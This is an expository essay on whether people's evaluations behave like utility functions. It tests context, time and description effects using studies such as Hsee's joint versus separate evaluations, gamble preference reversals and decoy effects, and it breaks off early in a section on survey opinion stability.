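# Evaluative attitudes and utility functions: consistency, stability and extensionality

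## Utility functions, attitudes and the three tests

A utility function assigns one number to each outcome a person might face, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. An attitude is a tendency to evaluate something with some degree of favour or disfavour. Economists and decision theorists use utility functions to explain what people choose and to work out what they ought to choose. Social psychologists use attitudes to explain ratings, votes, donations and much other behaviour. Both describe what people value, and for many purposes the difference hardly matters. For example, someone who likes coffee more than tea has a more favourable attitude to coffee, and any utility function for that person gives coffee the higher number.

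A utility function gives an outcome, such as a cup of coffee, the same number whatever else is on offer, whatever the day and however it is described. People's evaluations often change with all three. In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argued that attitudes describe people better than preferences in the economist's sense do. The dispute matters in practice because some economists use contingent valuation, which puts money values on clean lakes and rare birds by asking people what they would pay for them.

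### From a ranking to a number

A preference is an agent's ranking of one option against another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes this comparative notion from ones like "good" or "desired", which apply to one item at a time. Before Vilfredo Pareto, economists largely took utility to be a quantity of pleasure, and held that a person preferred whatever yielded more of it. Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should ask only which of two options a person ranks higher. Since then, economists have treated preference as basic and utility as a way of representing it.

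Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, picture a person's preferences as the answers to a questionnaire with one question for every pair of options. The answers contain the ranking and nothing about how strongly the person feels. Write A ≽ B for "the agent ranks A at least as high as B". The agent strictly prefers A to B if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and is indifferent if both hold. Economists then impose two conditions:

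- Completeness: for any two options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both).
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Suppose Ana ranks coffee above tea, tea above water, and coffee above water. We can score each drink by counting how many of the three drinks it is at least as good as, including itself. Coffee gets 3, tea 2 and water 1. If Ana were indifferent between coffee and tea, both would get 3 and water would still get 1.

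The recipe works for any finite list. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A's count cannot be lower than B's. If Ana strictly prefers A, then A's count also includes A itself and B's does not, so A's count is higher. Completeness guarantees that one of these cases applies to every pair. Without transitivity, no recipe works. An agent who strictly prefers coffee to tea, tea to water and water to coffee would need u(coffee) > u(tea) > u(water) > u(coffee), but no number is greater than itself. Numbers also cannot represent an agent who has no ranking between two options, because any two numbers are either equal or one is greater than the other.

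Ana's numbers are ordinal, so only their order means anything. The numbers 900, 12 and −5 represent her ranking just as well as 3, 2 and 1, and the large gap between 900 and 12 does not mean that she strongly prefers coffee. To give the gaps a meaning, decision theorists add assumptions about how she ranks lotteries. The tests below do not require those assumptions, so they are easier to pass.

With infinitely many outcomes, completeness and transitivity may not guarantee that a utility function exists. For example, an agent might rank bundles of two goods, each available in any amount between 0 and 1, by always preferring more of the first good and using the second only to break ties. This ranking is complete and transitive, but no utility function can represent it. Each amount of the first good would need its own separate interval of utility numbers, to leave room for differences in the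 second. Each interval would contain a different fraction, and there are fewer fractions than amounts of the first good. None of the examples that follow depends on this.

### Why accept the two conditions?

The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* points out that economists use the same theory to describe how people choose and to say how they ought to choose. The best-known argument that people ought to have transitive preferences is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A. A dealer swaps it for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging her 10 cents each time. She has A again but is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

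The money-pump argument assumes more than cyclic preferences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. It also assumes that stamps and money combine into packages that the collector can rank, and that however much she has already paid, she would pay some further sum for the next swap. Donald Davidson's defence of transitivity does not rely on trades. He argued that if "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what anyone meant by assigning numbers to lengths, and that the same holds for "preferred to". That seems right about the numbers, but it does not show that people have anything for the numbers to measure.

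In one everyday counterexample, a drinker compares 1,000 cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each later cup with one grain more than the cup before. Nobody can taste a one-grain difference, so the drinker is indifferent between each cup and the next, yet may strictly prefer the first cup to the last. In another, an agent compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The agent prefers box 1 to box 2 because of its red ball, box 2 to box 3 because of its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 because of its blue ball. In each comparison the other two colours look equally good, so a single ball decides it, and the three preferences form a cycle.

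Completeness has fewer defenders. A person may have no answer to whether losing the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, and this does not seem to be a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many theorists hold that rationality constrains only the judgements an agent actually makes. Most of them, following Richard Jeffrey, still require that the gaps could be filled without violating transitivity or any other requirement of rationality. The tests below concern evaluations people do make, so no one fails them by having a gap in their ranking.

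### What an attitude is

The social psychologists Eagly and Chaiken (1993) define an attitude as a psychological tendency that people express when they evaluate a particular entity "with some degree of favor or disfavor". Albarracin (2021) calls this perhaps the most conventional definition in current use. In *Attitudes*, Tormala and Rucker (2025) define an attitude more simply as a person's general evaluation of a target. The target can be nearly anything, such as a politician, a soft drink, a new law or a historical figure.

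Eagly and Chaiken distinguish the inner tendency from the responses that express it. From here on, "evaluation" means one such response, the judgement that an attitude yields on one occasion, whether expressed as a rating, a sum of money or a choice. Researchers observe evaluations and infer the attitude behind them, so if a person's evaluation changes between Monday and Friday, the attitude may have changed, or the same attitude may have produced a different response. Psychologists also disagree about how much of an attitude exists between occasions. Some think people construct it afresh whenever a question calls for it, though Tormala and Rucker report a general consensus that people can store attitudes in memory and retrieve them.

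The definition of an attitude requires only one object, so a person can have an attitude to whales without ranking whales against anything. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, in *Who Cares?*, identify this as a basic disagreement between the disciplines. In the economic approach, people have no true attitude to a single object, only a ranking that researchers infer from choices between costly alternatives. Some economists also treat preferences as mental states, so the difference is not simply that psychologists study minds and economists study behaviour. Rubinstein and Salant, both economic theorists, describe preferences as a mental attitude towards objects, which a theorist can define even where nobody has a choice to make.

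Kahneman and colleagues gave a partial list of the ways in which attitudes differ from preferences:

1. An attitude consists in the emotional value of an object that a person considers by itself. It does not consist in choices.
2. The same object can evoke different valuations under different descriptions and in different contexts.
3. Separate attitudes to two objects may fail to predict which one a person will choose, because a direct comparison can make some features more prominent, or because the objects belong to different categories.
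4. The attitude to a set of similar things often follows the feeling about one typical member, and the size of the set counts for little.
5. Some measures of an attitude are more precise and less open to bias than others, and answers in dollars do worst.

Extension neglect means ignoring the size of a set. The name is confusing because extensionality is a different condition, which requires that two descriptions of the same thing receive the same evaluation. Someone who would pay no more to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000 shows extension neglect, but may still evaluate each outcome the same way however it is described.

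None of the five points on the list concerns change over time. A person could fit all five and still give the same answers every week for a year, so the stability of evaluations needs separate evidence.

Kahneman and colleagues claimed that people have attitudes and not preferences "perhaps in every domain, but certainly in the domain of public concerns". They acknowledged that all their evidence came from answers to hypothetical questions about public issues, which they called favourable terrain. Their claim about public concerns therefore deserves separate treatment from their more tentative claim about every domain.

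### Three tests

Kahneman and colleagues proposed that researchers can measure how much a person likes a given description of an object in a given context. If we add the time of the judgement, we can write the person's evaluation as v(d, c, t), where d is the description, c is the context (the other things the person considers along with the object) and t is the time. The utility u(x) depends only on x, the outcome that d describes.

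On any single occasion, v looks like a utility function. If Ana rates ten films on a scale from 0 to 10 this evening, her ratings give a complete and transitive order whether or not she has stable tastes in film, because numbers cannot form a cycle. Any departure from a utility function can only appear between occasions. Each of the three tests therefore compares occasions, holding two of v's arguments fixed and varying the third.

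- Context: if one option gets a higher evaluation than another in context c, it also gets the higher evaluation in every other context c′.
- Time: if one option gets a higher evaluation than another at time t, it also gets the higher evaluation at every other time t′, provided that the person has learned nothing relevant in between.
- Description: if d and d′ describe the same outcome, then replacing d with d′ never changes that outcome's place in the order relative to any other option.

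A person who passes all three tests has a utility function u, at least over a finite list of outcomes. We can construct u by taking the person's order on any one occasion and counting, as with Ana's drinks. Because the person passes the tests, the same u reproduces their order in every other context, time and description.

All three tests concern the order of the ratings. If Ana adds two points to every rating when the sun shines, v changes, but u can stay the same. This is true of any change that stretches or squeezes the ratings without reordering them. But if A is rated above B on one occasion and below B on another, u(A) would have to be both larger and smaller than u(B).

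Kahneman and colleagues reported an experiment that contains both kinds of change. Participants judged two problems: damage to coral reefs from cyanide fishing in Asia, and a rise in multiple myeloma (a cancer) among the elderly. Each participant evaluated one problem first, then saw the other, with instructions to consider both before answering. One sample of 100 museum visitors rated importance from 0 to 6. In a second study, 261 people in Austin, Texas, stated how much they would pay towards a solution.

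| Average evaluation | Coral reefs | Myeloma |
|---|---|---|
| Importance, problem judged first | 3.78 | 3.24 |
| Importance, problem judged second | 3.62 | 4.26 |
| Willingness to pay, problem judged first | $45 | $69 |
| Willingness to pay, problem judged second | $59 | $109 |

The importance ratings fail the context test. Coral reefs get the higher average rating when people judge each problem without the other, but myeloma gets the higher rating once they have both in mind. The dollar answers pass because myeloma leads in both contexts. Both sums rise in the second context, and the sum for myeloma rises much more, but a utility function with u(myeloma) = 2 and u(coral reefs) = 1 reproduces the order in both rows. Kahneman and colleagues found the effect of context statistically significant in the dollar answers too, and they were right to count it as an effect on the evaluation, but an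 ordinal utility function does not have to explain it. The figures are also averages over different people, since whoever judged coral reefs first judged myeloma second. They show that no single u fits the average importance ratings, but not how many individuals would reverse their order.

An invented case illustrates the time test. On Monday Ben rates a holiday in the mountains 8, one by the sea 6 and one in a city 5. On Friday, tired and cross, he rates them 6, 4 and 3. Every rating has dropped by two points, but the numbers 3, 2 and 1 still represent him on both days. If he had rated them 5, 6 and 3 on Friday, he would have put the sea above the mountains, and no single u could represent him on both days. But if he had read in the meantime that the mountain road was closed, the reversal would not count as a failure, because he would have been evaluating a different outcome on Friday.

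A person can violate extensionality, which requires equal evaluations, and still pass the description test, which requires only that the order stay the same. Kahneman and colleagues mention packaged meat that a shop can label either as 5% fat or as 95% fat-free. Suppose Carla rates the meat 6 under the first label and 7 under the second, and rates chicken 8 and sausages 4. She has violated extensionality, but the meat ranks between the chicken and the sausages under either label, so she passes the description test on this short list. If she instead rates the chicken 6.5, it ranks above the meat labelled 5% fat but below the meat labelled 95% fat-free, so she fails the test.

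Carla may not be able to take much comfort from passing the test on a short list of options, because a longer list is more likely to include one that falls between her two evaluations of the pack. If the options include amounts of money, one will fall into nearly any gap. For example, if she would pay at most $4.00 for the pack under one label and $3.60 under the other, she would prefer the pack to $3.80 under the first label and the $3.80 to the pack under the second.

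### Passing by construction

A utility function u passes all three tests automatically because its only argument is the outcome, so the value it assigns to an outcome cannot change with context, day or wording. This is a fact about the notation, and anyone who says that utility functions are consistent and attitudes are not is comparing a mathematical object with a person.

It is easy to make preferences consistent by definition. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, the philosopher Wedgwood gives a deliberately silly example in which "Dana prefers A to B" means that Dana expects more money from A than from B. Dana's preferences are then certain to be transitive, because amounts of money are. But "prefers" has lost its connection with sensible choice. If everyone always chose what they preferred in this sense, nobody would pay more for an insurance policy than its expected payout,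 and there would be no insurance business.

A subtler way to guarantee that people pass the tests is to describe the outcomes more finely. Someone who picks bread for breakfast when there is butter, and cereal when there is none, seems to fail the context test. The failure disappears if "bread with butter available" and "bread without butter available" count as different outcomes. That is sensible here, because butter changes what the person gets to eat. But a theorist could treat every combination of description, context and time as a separate outcome, and then v would be a utility function and nobody could fail. Rubinstein and Salant allow that people need not perceive objects objectively, so one person may think of a red triangle as a triangle and another as a red object. The three tests are therefore informative only if someone decides beforehand which differences count as differences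 in outcome.

Decision theory's representation theorems show that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, then a utility function represents those preferences. The theorems alone do not show that rational people must have utility functions. Wedgwood distinguishes two views of what the function is. On one view, it only redescribes the agent's preference ranking. On the other, it measures the strength of real preferences in the agent's mind, and could exist even where the ranking has gaps and the theorem does not apply. Cyclic preferences cannot follow a utility function on either view, because preferences that do are transitive.

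Suppose a person picks one or more acceptable options from each menu. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice*, when the set of options is finite, some preference relation accounts for all the person's choices if and only if the choices obey the weak axiom of revealed preference. Roughly, the axiom requires that if a person picks A when B is available, then on any other menu containing both, B is acceptable only if A is too. A diner who takes only fish from a menu of fish and steak, and only steak from a menu of fish, steak and lamb, breaks the axiom. Checking for such reversals is the context test applied to choices instead of ratings.

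Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, extended the theory to cover presentation. In their model, a choice depends on a set of alternatives A and a frame f, which is observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives but affects the choice anyway. (Dalton and Ghosal note that Bernheim and Rangel have a similar model, with "ancillary conditions" in place of frames.) Salant and Rubinstein worked out when a single complete and transitive ranking still fits, meaning that the options a person chooses from A under at least one frame are exactly the top-ranked options in A. Frames can then only break ties. For example, a utility function can still represent the choices of a shopper who buys whichever of two soaps is at eye level if she ranks them equally, but not if she buys the one at eye level even when she ranks the other higher.

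Whether real people meet the conditions of these theorems is an empirical question, for choices as much as for ratings on a questionnaire. Kahneman and colleagues accepted that someone could adopt their account of hypothetical survey answers and keep the standard model of rational choice for decisions with more at stake. They took this to be the position of economists such as Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman, who criticise contingent valuation without abandoning the concept of preferences. Kahneman and colleagues themselves expected that many economically significant actions would also be fairly direct expressions of feeling. Deciding between these two views requires observing people's choices when they have something to lose and the alternatives, the day or the description changes.

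## How context changes an evaluation

People call a subcompact car small and a bald eagle big, although the car is far larger than the bird. Kahneman and colleagues use this example to introduce norm theory, Kahneman and Miller's 1986 account of judgement. According to norm theory, a person who considers an object by itself thinks of similar objects and judges it against them. People therefore compare the car with other cars and the eagle with other birds. Feelings are relative in the same way. A guest's rude remark at a party can make people very angry even though murder is much worse, because they are not comparing the remark with murder.

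Norm theory also implies that features common to the whole evoked set make no difference to the judgement. Someone who considers multiple myeloma alone will compare it with other health problems. All of them harm people, so the fact that myeloma does too does not raise its rating, and it looks fairly minor by comparison. Damage to coral reefs looks serious compared with other environmental problems. When someone considers the two together, they compare them with each other, and the difference between harming people and harming reefs becomes obvious.

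The reversal in the importance ratings for reefs and myeloma fits this pattern. Kahneman and colleagues found the same reversal when participants rated the satisfaction they would expect from contributing to a solution. Among 130 people in Austin, reefs led by 3.47 to 2.98 when people judged each problem first, and myeloma led by 3.76 to 3.05 when they judged each problem second. In the dollar answers, myeloma led in both positions and only the gap changed. When people judged one problem at a time, therefore, their ratings favoured reefs but their dollar answers favoured myeloma.

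The change in the dollar gap still matters to Kahneman and colleagues. "Important" is a relative word, like "big", so a change in importance ratings might only reflect a change in how people use the scale. But if someone's estimate of an eagle's length in metres changed after they looked at a car, we would conclude that the eagle now looked different to them. Kahneman and colleagues argue that dollars are like metres, so if context changes a dollar amount, the evaluation itself must have changed. The analogy is not entirely convincing, because people have a much firmer idea of how long a metre is than of how much concern a $50 contribution expresses.

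In a study of punitive damages, judging two cases together reversed which one received the larger median award. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein asked 114 people eligible for jury service to set punitive damages against a company in one or both of two cases. One involved a child seriously injured because of a flawed child-safety cap, and the other involved business fraud. Participants learned that the victims had already won compensation of $500,000 for the injury and $10 million for the fraud. Those who judged a single case set a median of $2 million for the injury and $5 million for the fraud. Of those who judged both, 75% punished the injury more heavily, and the medians were $2.5 million for the injury and $0.5 million for the fraud.

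Most of the change came from the fraud case, where the median fell to a tenth of its former level. Participants were apparently much less outraged by a purely financial loss when they compared it with a child's serious injury. The $10 million in compensation may also have acted as an anchor, a number that biases later answers towards it, but participants who judged both cases saw the same number and still set a low award in the fraud case. Real juries never consider two such cases together, so their awards presumably resemble the separate judgements.

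### Attributes that are hard to judge alone

Norm theory explains what people compare an object with. It does not explain why a comparison should favour one option over the other when both belong to the same category. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, proposed that some attributes are easy to judge alone and others are hard. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, work through the idea with two business-school applicants, one with an admission test score of 610 and the other with 590. In joint evaluation, where people judge the options side by side, the applicant with 610 always does better on this attribute. In separate evaluation, where people judge one option at a time, the result depends on what they know about the test:

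- If they know only that higher scores are better, neither number means much to them and the two applicants get about the same rating.
- If they also know the average score, they tend to treat anything above it as good and anything below it as bad. With an average of 500, both applicants look good. With an average of 600, one looks good and the other bad.
- If they know the best and worst possible scores, the higher score gets the higher rating, and the gap is larger when scores run from 550 to 650 than when they run from 400 to 800.

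Suppose two options differ on two attributes, one easy to judge and one hard, and each option is better on one of them. In separate evaluation, the easy attribute largely determines how the options rank. In joint evaluation, comparing the options makes the hard attribute easier to judge, so it has more influence. If its influence grows enough, the ranking reverses.

Hsee tested this with 112 students who imagined hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 KY programs. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students rated on a four-point scale how clear an idea they had of what the numbers meant, giving the grades 3.7 and the experience 2.1. Students who saw only one candidate offered an average of $32,700 to the one with better grades and $26,800 to the one with more experience. Those who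 saw both offered $31,200 and $33,200 respectively. The difference between these last two offers was not statistically significant, but the change between conditions was far too large to be due to chance. Hsee also reports that he could create or remove such reversals by making an attribute easier or harder to judge.

An employer who sees only that a candidate has written ten KY programs may not know whether ten is a lot. When she sees another candidate with 70, she learns something about what programmers in this language can do, and she may sensibly change her mind about the first candidate's skill. This may not be a failure of the context test, since she could have had one utility function all along, with skill as the outcome she cares about.

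Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White as the original demonstration of this kind of reversal. Participants imagined a dispute with a neighbour over the proceeds of a vacant lot. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each of them $500. When participants compared the two, 75% found the first more acceptable. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split as more acceptable. It is hard to see what participants could learn about $600 from seeing $500, so the excuse that they learned something from the comparison is less plausible here.

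Few decisions outside a laboratory are purely joint or purely separate. Someone looking for a house may see several in one weekend, reject them all, and then judge new ones one at a time as they come up for sale, while still remembering the others. Hsee and colleagues therefore treat the two modes as ends of a continuum, and most of their evidence comes from purely joint or purely separate evaluations.

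### When less seems better

In each of these cases, both options had some advantage. *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) removed this trade-off. In one experiment, 69 students stated the most they would pay for ice cream from a beach vendor, either 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup or 7 ounces heaped over the top of a 5-ounce cup. In another, 104 students did the same for dinnerware in a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact. The larger set had the same 24 plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, so 31 of its 40 pieces were intact.

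| Average willingness to pay | Judged alone | Judged together |
|---|---|---|
| 8 oz of ice cream, cup not full | $1.66 | $1.85 |
| 7 oz of ice cream, cup overfull | $2.26 | $1.56 |
| Dinnerware, 31 intact pieces and 9 broken | $23.25 | $32.03 |
| Dinnerware, 24 intact pieces | $32.69 | $29.70 |

Students who saw one serving of ice cream judged it by whether the cup was full, because that is easy to see and few people know what 8 ounces of ice cream is worth. They likewise judged the dinnerware by whether the set was complete. In a third study, which used gifts from different categories, students thought a friend more generous for giving a $45 scarf, from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50, than for giving a $55 coat, from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500. The average ratings were 5.63 for the scarf and 5.00 for the coat, out of 6.

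Participants in the separate conditions each saw only one option, so none of them chose the worse option over the better one. Hsee points out that the results therefore do not strictly show people violating dominance, the principle that one should not prefer an option that is worse in some respect and better in none. But the results are difficult to explain as learning, because a student who knows that a set contains 31 sound pieces can work out that 31 pieces include 24 without seeing a smaller set.

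The findings for separate evaluation have replicated better than those for joint evaluation. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated the three studies with 403 participants and an analysis plan registered in advance. In separate evaluation, the differences between averages were 0.99 standard deviations for the gifts, 0.32 for the ice cream and 0.76 for the dinnerware, all clearly above zero. In joint evaluation, people still valued the larger serving of ice cream more (0.33), but the advantage of the larger dinnerware set was only 0.09, with a margin of error that included zero, perhaps because some people didn't want the nine broken pieces. The dinnerware replication therefore confirms that people undervalue the larger set when they see one set at a time, but not that they prefer it when they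 see both.

Hsee's original dinnerware figures are still useful for showing how two orderly sets of judgements can conflict. Imagine that one person, Eva, gives exactly the average answers, and that the shop charges $28 for any set. If she sees the smaller set alone, she buys it, because it is worth $32.69 to her. If she sees the larger set alone, on a day when she has forgotten the smaller one, she keeps her money, because the set is worth only $23.25 to her. If she sees both, she values the larger set at $32.03 and the smaller at $29.70. Her two rankings, from best to worst, are:

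- Alone: smaller set, $28, larger set.
- Together: larger set, smaller set, $28.

Each ranking is complete and transitive, and a utility function can represent either one. But if we take the comparison between the sets from the second ranking and the comparisons with money from the first, we get u(larger) > u(smaller) > u($28) > u(larger), which no numbers satisfy. Eva's preferences then form the kind of cycle that a money pump exploits, although her judgements on any one occasion were not cyclic.

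### Which context should count

If someone has to act on one of Eva's rankings, Kahneman and colleagues would favour the joint one. They argue that decisions that take in more considerations and a broader context are more likely to be stable and to meet standards of rationality. For example, people apparently give public health priority over ecology, but this priority affects an evaluation only when they compare the two. Kahneman and colleagues require the comparisons to be truly broad and impartially chosen. This condition is demanding, because an official who wants to influence how the public ranks reefs can place them beside a childhood cancer to lower their rank or beside litter on a beach to raise it.

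Hsee is less sure that joint evaluation is better. He agrees that it tracks the objective quality of the options more closely, but people usually consume things one at a time. Someone enjoying an overfull cup of ice cream does not think about a larger cup she could have had. So separate evaluation may better predict how much people will enjoy what they get. In Hsee's example, a critic reads two versions of a novel and recommends one, but readers, who will see only the published version, would have liked the other more.

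There is some evidence that joint evaluation can make differences look more important than they will feel, even if it helps people notice that 31 plates and cups are more than 24. Hsee and Zhang asked people to predict how happy they would be in situations such as selling 80 or 160 copies of a book, and Anvari and colleagues repeated the research in 2021. In the first study of the replication, as in the original, people who considered the numbers side by side overpredicted the difference in happiness, relative to people who considered one number. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the replication's outcome as mixed.

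### Choosing and pricing

Choosing between two things requires a comparison, but people can put a price on something without considering any alternative. Kahneman and Ritov (1994), whose study Kahneman and colleagues summarise, used this difference to test whether the available comparisons affect people's evaluations. They made seven pairs of public problems, each with one ecological and one public health problem. One group was told to consider 12 to 14 problems independently and state what they would pay towards solving each. The other group heard that the budget might force a choice between two projects and said which one they would keep.

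Of the people who stated different sums for the two problems in a pair, 41% on average offered more for public health, but when people had to choose, 66% of the responses favoured public health. The difference was statistically significant in all seven pairs. If the two groups were alike and few people stated equal sums, about a quarter of people would have ranked the problems differently under the two procedures. In five control pairs, both problems came from the same category, and people favoured the same problem to about the same degree whether they stated sums or chose. This is good evidence that the categories matter, because a general difference between stating sums and choosing should have appeared in the control pairs too.

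According to norm theory, this happens because of what people have in mind when they judge. In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, the psychologists Walasek and Brown (2023) suggest a more radical explanation, that people have no general scale of value, only "covering values" that apply in particular contexts. For example, a university may have to choose between a heavily cited researcher whose students rate her teaching 4 out of 10 and a less cited colleague whose teaching is rated 7. The university can rank the two as researchers or as teachers, but on Walasek and Brown's view there is no further quantity, such as "academic quality", on which it could weigh one ranking against the other. If so, reversals are to be expected, because a change of context can change which covering value people use. Walasek and Brown admit that the absence of a general scale is hard to prove.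 The reversals also fit a view on which people do have a general scale and the context changes how much weight each attribute gets.

Kahneman and Ritov changed two things at once, the context and the kind of answer. Economists usually assume that the kind of answer makes no difference. Procedure invariance is the condition that equivalent ways of asking, such as choosing, pricing and rating, reveal the same ranking. The best-known evidence against it comes from gambles, and Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews its history. In one study, on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, he and Lichtenstein offered gamblers pairs of bets in chips worth 25 cents each. One pair was:

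- Likely win: an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24.
- Long shot: a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5.

Both bets are worth nine chips on average. Each gambler first chose between them and later stated a minimum selling price for each. The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but of those who chose the likely win, 87% set a higher price on the long shot. Because the same people gave both answers, differences between groups cannot explain the reversal.

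To see what has gone wrong, write N for the likely win, L for the long shot, and c(N) and c(L) for the prices. Procedure invariance implies that a gambler is indifferent between a bet and the price he sets on it. A gambler who chooses N but prices L higher would then need

u(c(N)) = u(N) > u(L) = u(c(L)) > u(c(N)),

where the last step holds because he prefers more money to less. This is a cycle, so either his preferences are not transitive or the price he names is not really worth the same to him as the bet.

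Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) devised a procedure to tell these possibilities apart. They found reversals in 40 to 50% of cases. Only 10% were intransitive, and the other 90% were failures of procedure invariance. Nearly two-thirds of the reversals came from overpricing the long shot, meaning that people priced it at a sum they would have chosen over the bet itself. Slovic adds that the term "overpricing" does not imply that the choice shows someone's true preference and the price is a mistake.

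The usual explanation is that people give more weight to an attribute when it is on the same scale as their answer. Prices and prizes are both in money, so a large prize influences a price more than a choice. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested this by replacing the cash prizes with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or dinner for two, and preference reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The effect also occurs without gambling. When people were offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash price on the later one.

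Hsee and colleagues argue that reversals between joint and separate evaluation are a different phenomenon, and the programmer study supports them. The students answered in salaries throughout, so a mismatch between scales cannot explain why their ranking changed. A theorist who tries to keep a single utility function by always asking in the same way, such as for prices, would therefore still have to deal with the effect of context.

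### Adding an option

Relying only on choices would not avoid all these problems, because choices also depend on context if a new option changes how people choose among the old ones. This is usually called a decoy effect, because the new option attracts few buyers itself but draws people towards one of its rivals. Davies (2007), in *Decision Behavior*, describes an example from Tversky and Simonson. They asked 60 people to choose between an Emerson microwave oven at $110 and a Panasonic at $180, both a third off the regular price. Another 60 people could also choose a second Panasonic, priced at $200 and only 10% off.

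| Oven | Two ovens on offer | Three ovens on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Emerson, $110 | 57% | 27% |
| Panasonic, $180 | 43% | 60% |
| Panasonic, $200 | not on offer | 13% |

The $200 oven made the $180 Panasonic look like a bargain but did little to change how the Emerson looked. If everyone had a fixed ranking, adding a third oven could take customers away from the $180 Panasonic but could not bring it any, apart from chance differences between the groups. Anyone who ranks that Panasonic first among the three ovens also ranks it above the Emerson when those are the only two.

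The microwave study had only sixty people per group, so the increase from 43% to 60% amounts to about ten people. It illustrates the effect but is weak evidence of how common or large the effect is. If the figures are representative, they count against the suggestion that only hypothetical prices and ratings depend on context, and that choices reveal a stable underlying ranking.

### Emotion, practice and markets

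Kahneman and colleagues locate the core of an attitude in emotion, and Lee, Amir and Ariely (2009), in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, found that people who rely on their feelings choose more consistently. In five experiments, participants studied a set of eight or ten gadgets, such as a pen with a built-in radio, and then chose between every possible pair in random order. Lee and colleagues counted the cycles of three, in which someone picked A over B, B over C, and C over A.

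Eight gadgets form 56 different sets of three. Two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three things are cyclic, so someone who chooses between each pair at random will produce 14 cycles on average. Lee and colleagues got about the same figure from a simulation. With eight gadgets, no group of participants averaged more than 2 cycles, so their choices were mostly transitive, at least within one sitting and one category of goods.

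The experiments varied how much people were likely to rely on emotion, mostly by indirect means. In the first, 534 people online chose among ten gadgets, and those who saw pictures made 2.7 cycles on average, against 4.6 for those who saw names. In another, 75 students at MIT chose among eight gadgets, with a chance to win one they had picked, and averaged 0.4 cycles with pictures, 1.4 with names and 1.2 with both. This suggests that pictures did more than help people remember their earlier choices, since a memory aid should have worked at least as well with the names added. Colour photographs led to fewer cycles than black-and-white ones (1.1 against 2.2). People holding a ten-digit code in memory, who had less attention to spare for deliberation, made fewer cycles than people with a three-digit code (0.7 against 1.9). In the remaining experiment, pictures made more difference to people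 the researchers had led to distrust their feelings.

Some of these results only just reach statistical significance, and the experiment with the codes had 40 participants. Still, all five point in the same direction, and they count against any simple association between emotion and incoherence. Norm theory is compatible with them, because Lee and colleagues set out to measure random error and say they were not studying systematic intransitivity. Their participants also compared gadgets with gadgets, and Kahneman and colleagues predict that liking and choice will agree when two objects evoke the same context. A person could choose among gadgets without any cycles and still reverse her ranking of a gadget and a charity when asked about them separately.

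There is better evidence that experience can reduce reversals. Hsee suggests that people in the ice cream business would not be misled by the size of the cup, because they know what a given amount of ice cream is worth, though he did not test this. Economists have run many tests with gambles. In 1979 Grether and Plott tried to discredit the psychologists' results as applied to economics. They listed thirteen objections, including that participants might behave strangely because the experimenters are psychologists, and designed their experiments to address them. The reversals remained even though Grether and Plott paid participants according to their answers, let them say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions.

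Other economists raised the stakes, put the money on the desk in front of the participant, or let participants trade the bets in an experimental market, and still found reversals. The reversals persisted even when Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien set up trades in which participants lost money for being inconsistent. Slovic reports that Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1994) eventually eliminated the reversals, in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

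So people can learn to price and choose consistently, and economists have a fair case for using a single utility function where traders repeatedly make the same kind of decision and lose money on mistakes. The market results do not establish that the traders had a stable ranking before they started, since the penalties may have taught them to adopt one. The results are also little help in understanding how people value coral reefs, since people do not trade the survival of reefs regularly and learn from their losses.

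## How stable evaluations are over days and weeks

In January 1980 and again in June, interviewers asked the same sample of Americans whether the United States should try very hard to get along with Russia, or whether that would be a big mistake. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, sorted the answers into "cooperate", "tougher", "middle" and "unsure". Only about half of the people fell into the same category both times, and about 30% would be expected to do so by chance. Roughly 13% switched between "cooperate" and "tougher". A question about cutting government services gave similar results, with about 10% changing sides.

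Overall support for cooperation rose only from about 41% in January to about 43% in June, so most of the individual changes cancelled out. News from Moscow is an unlikely cause of those changes, since news tends to shift opinion in one direction.

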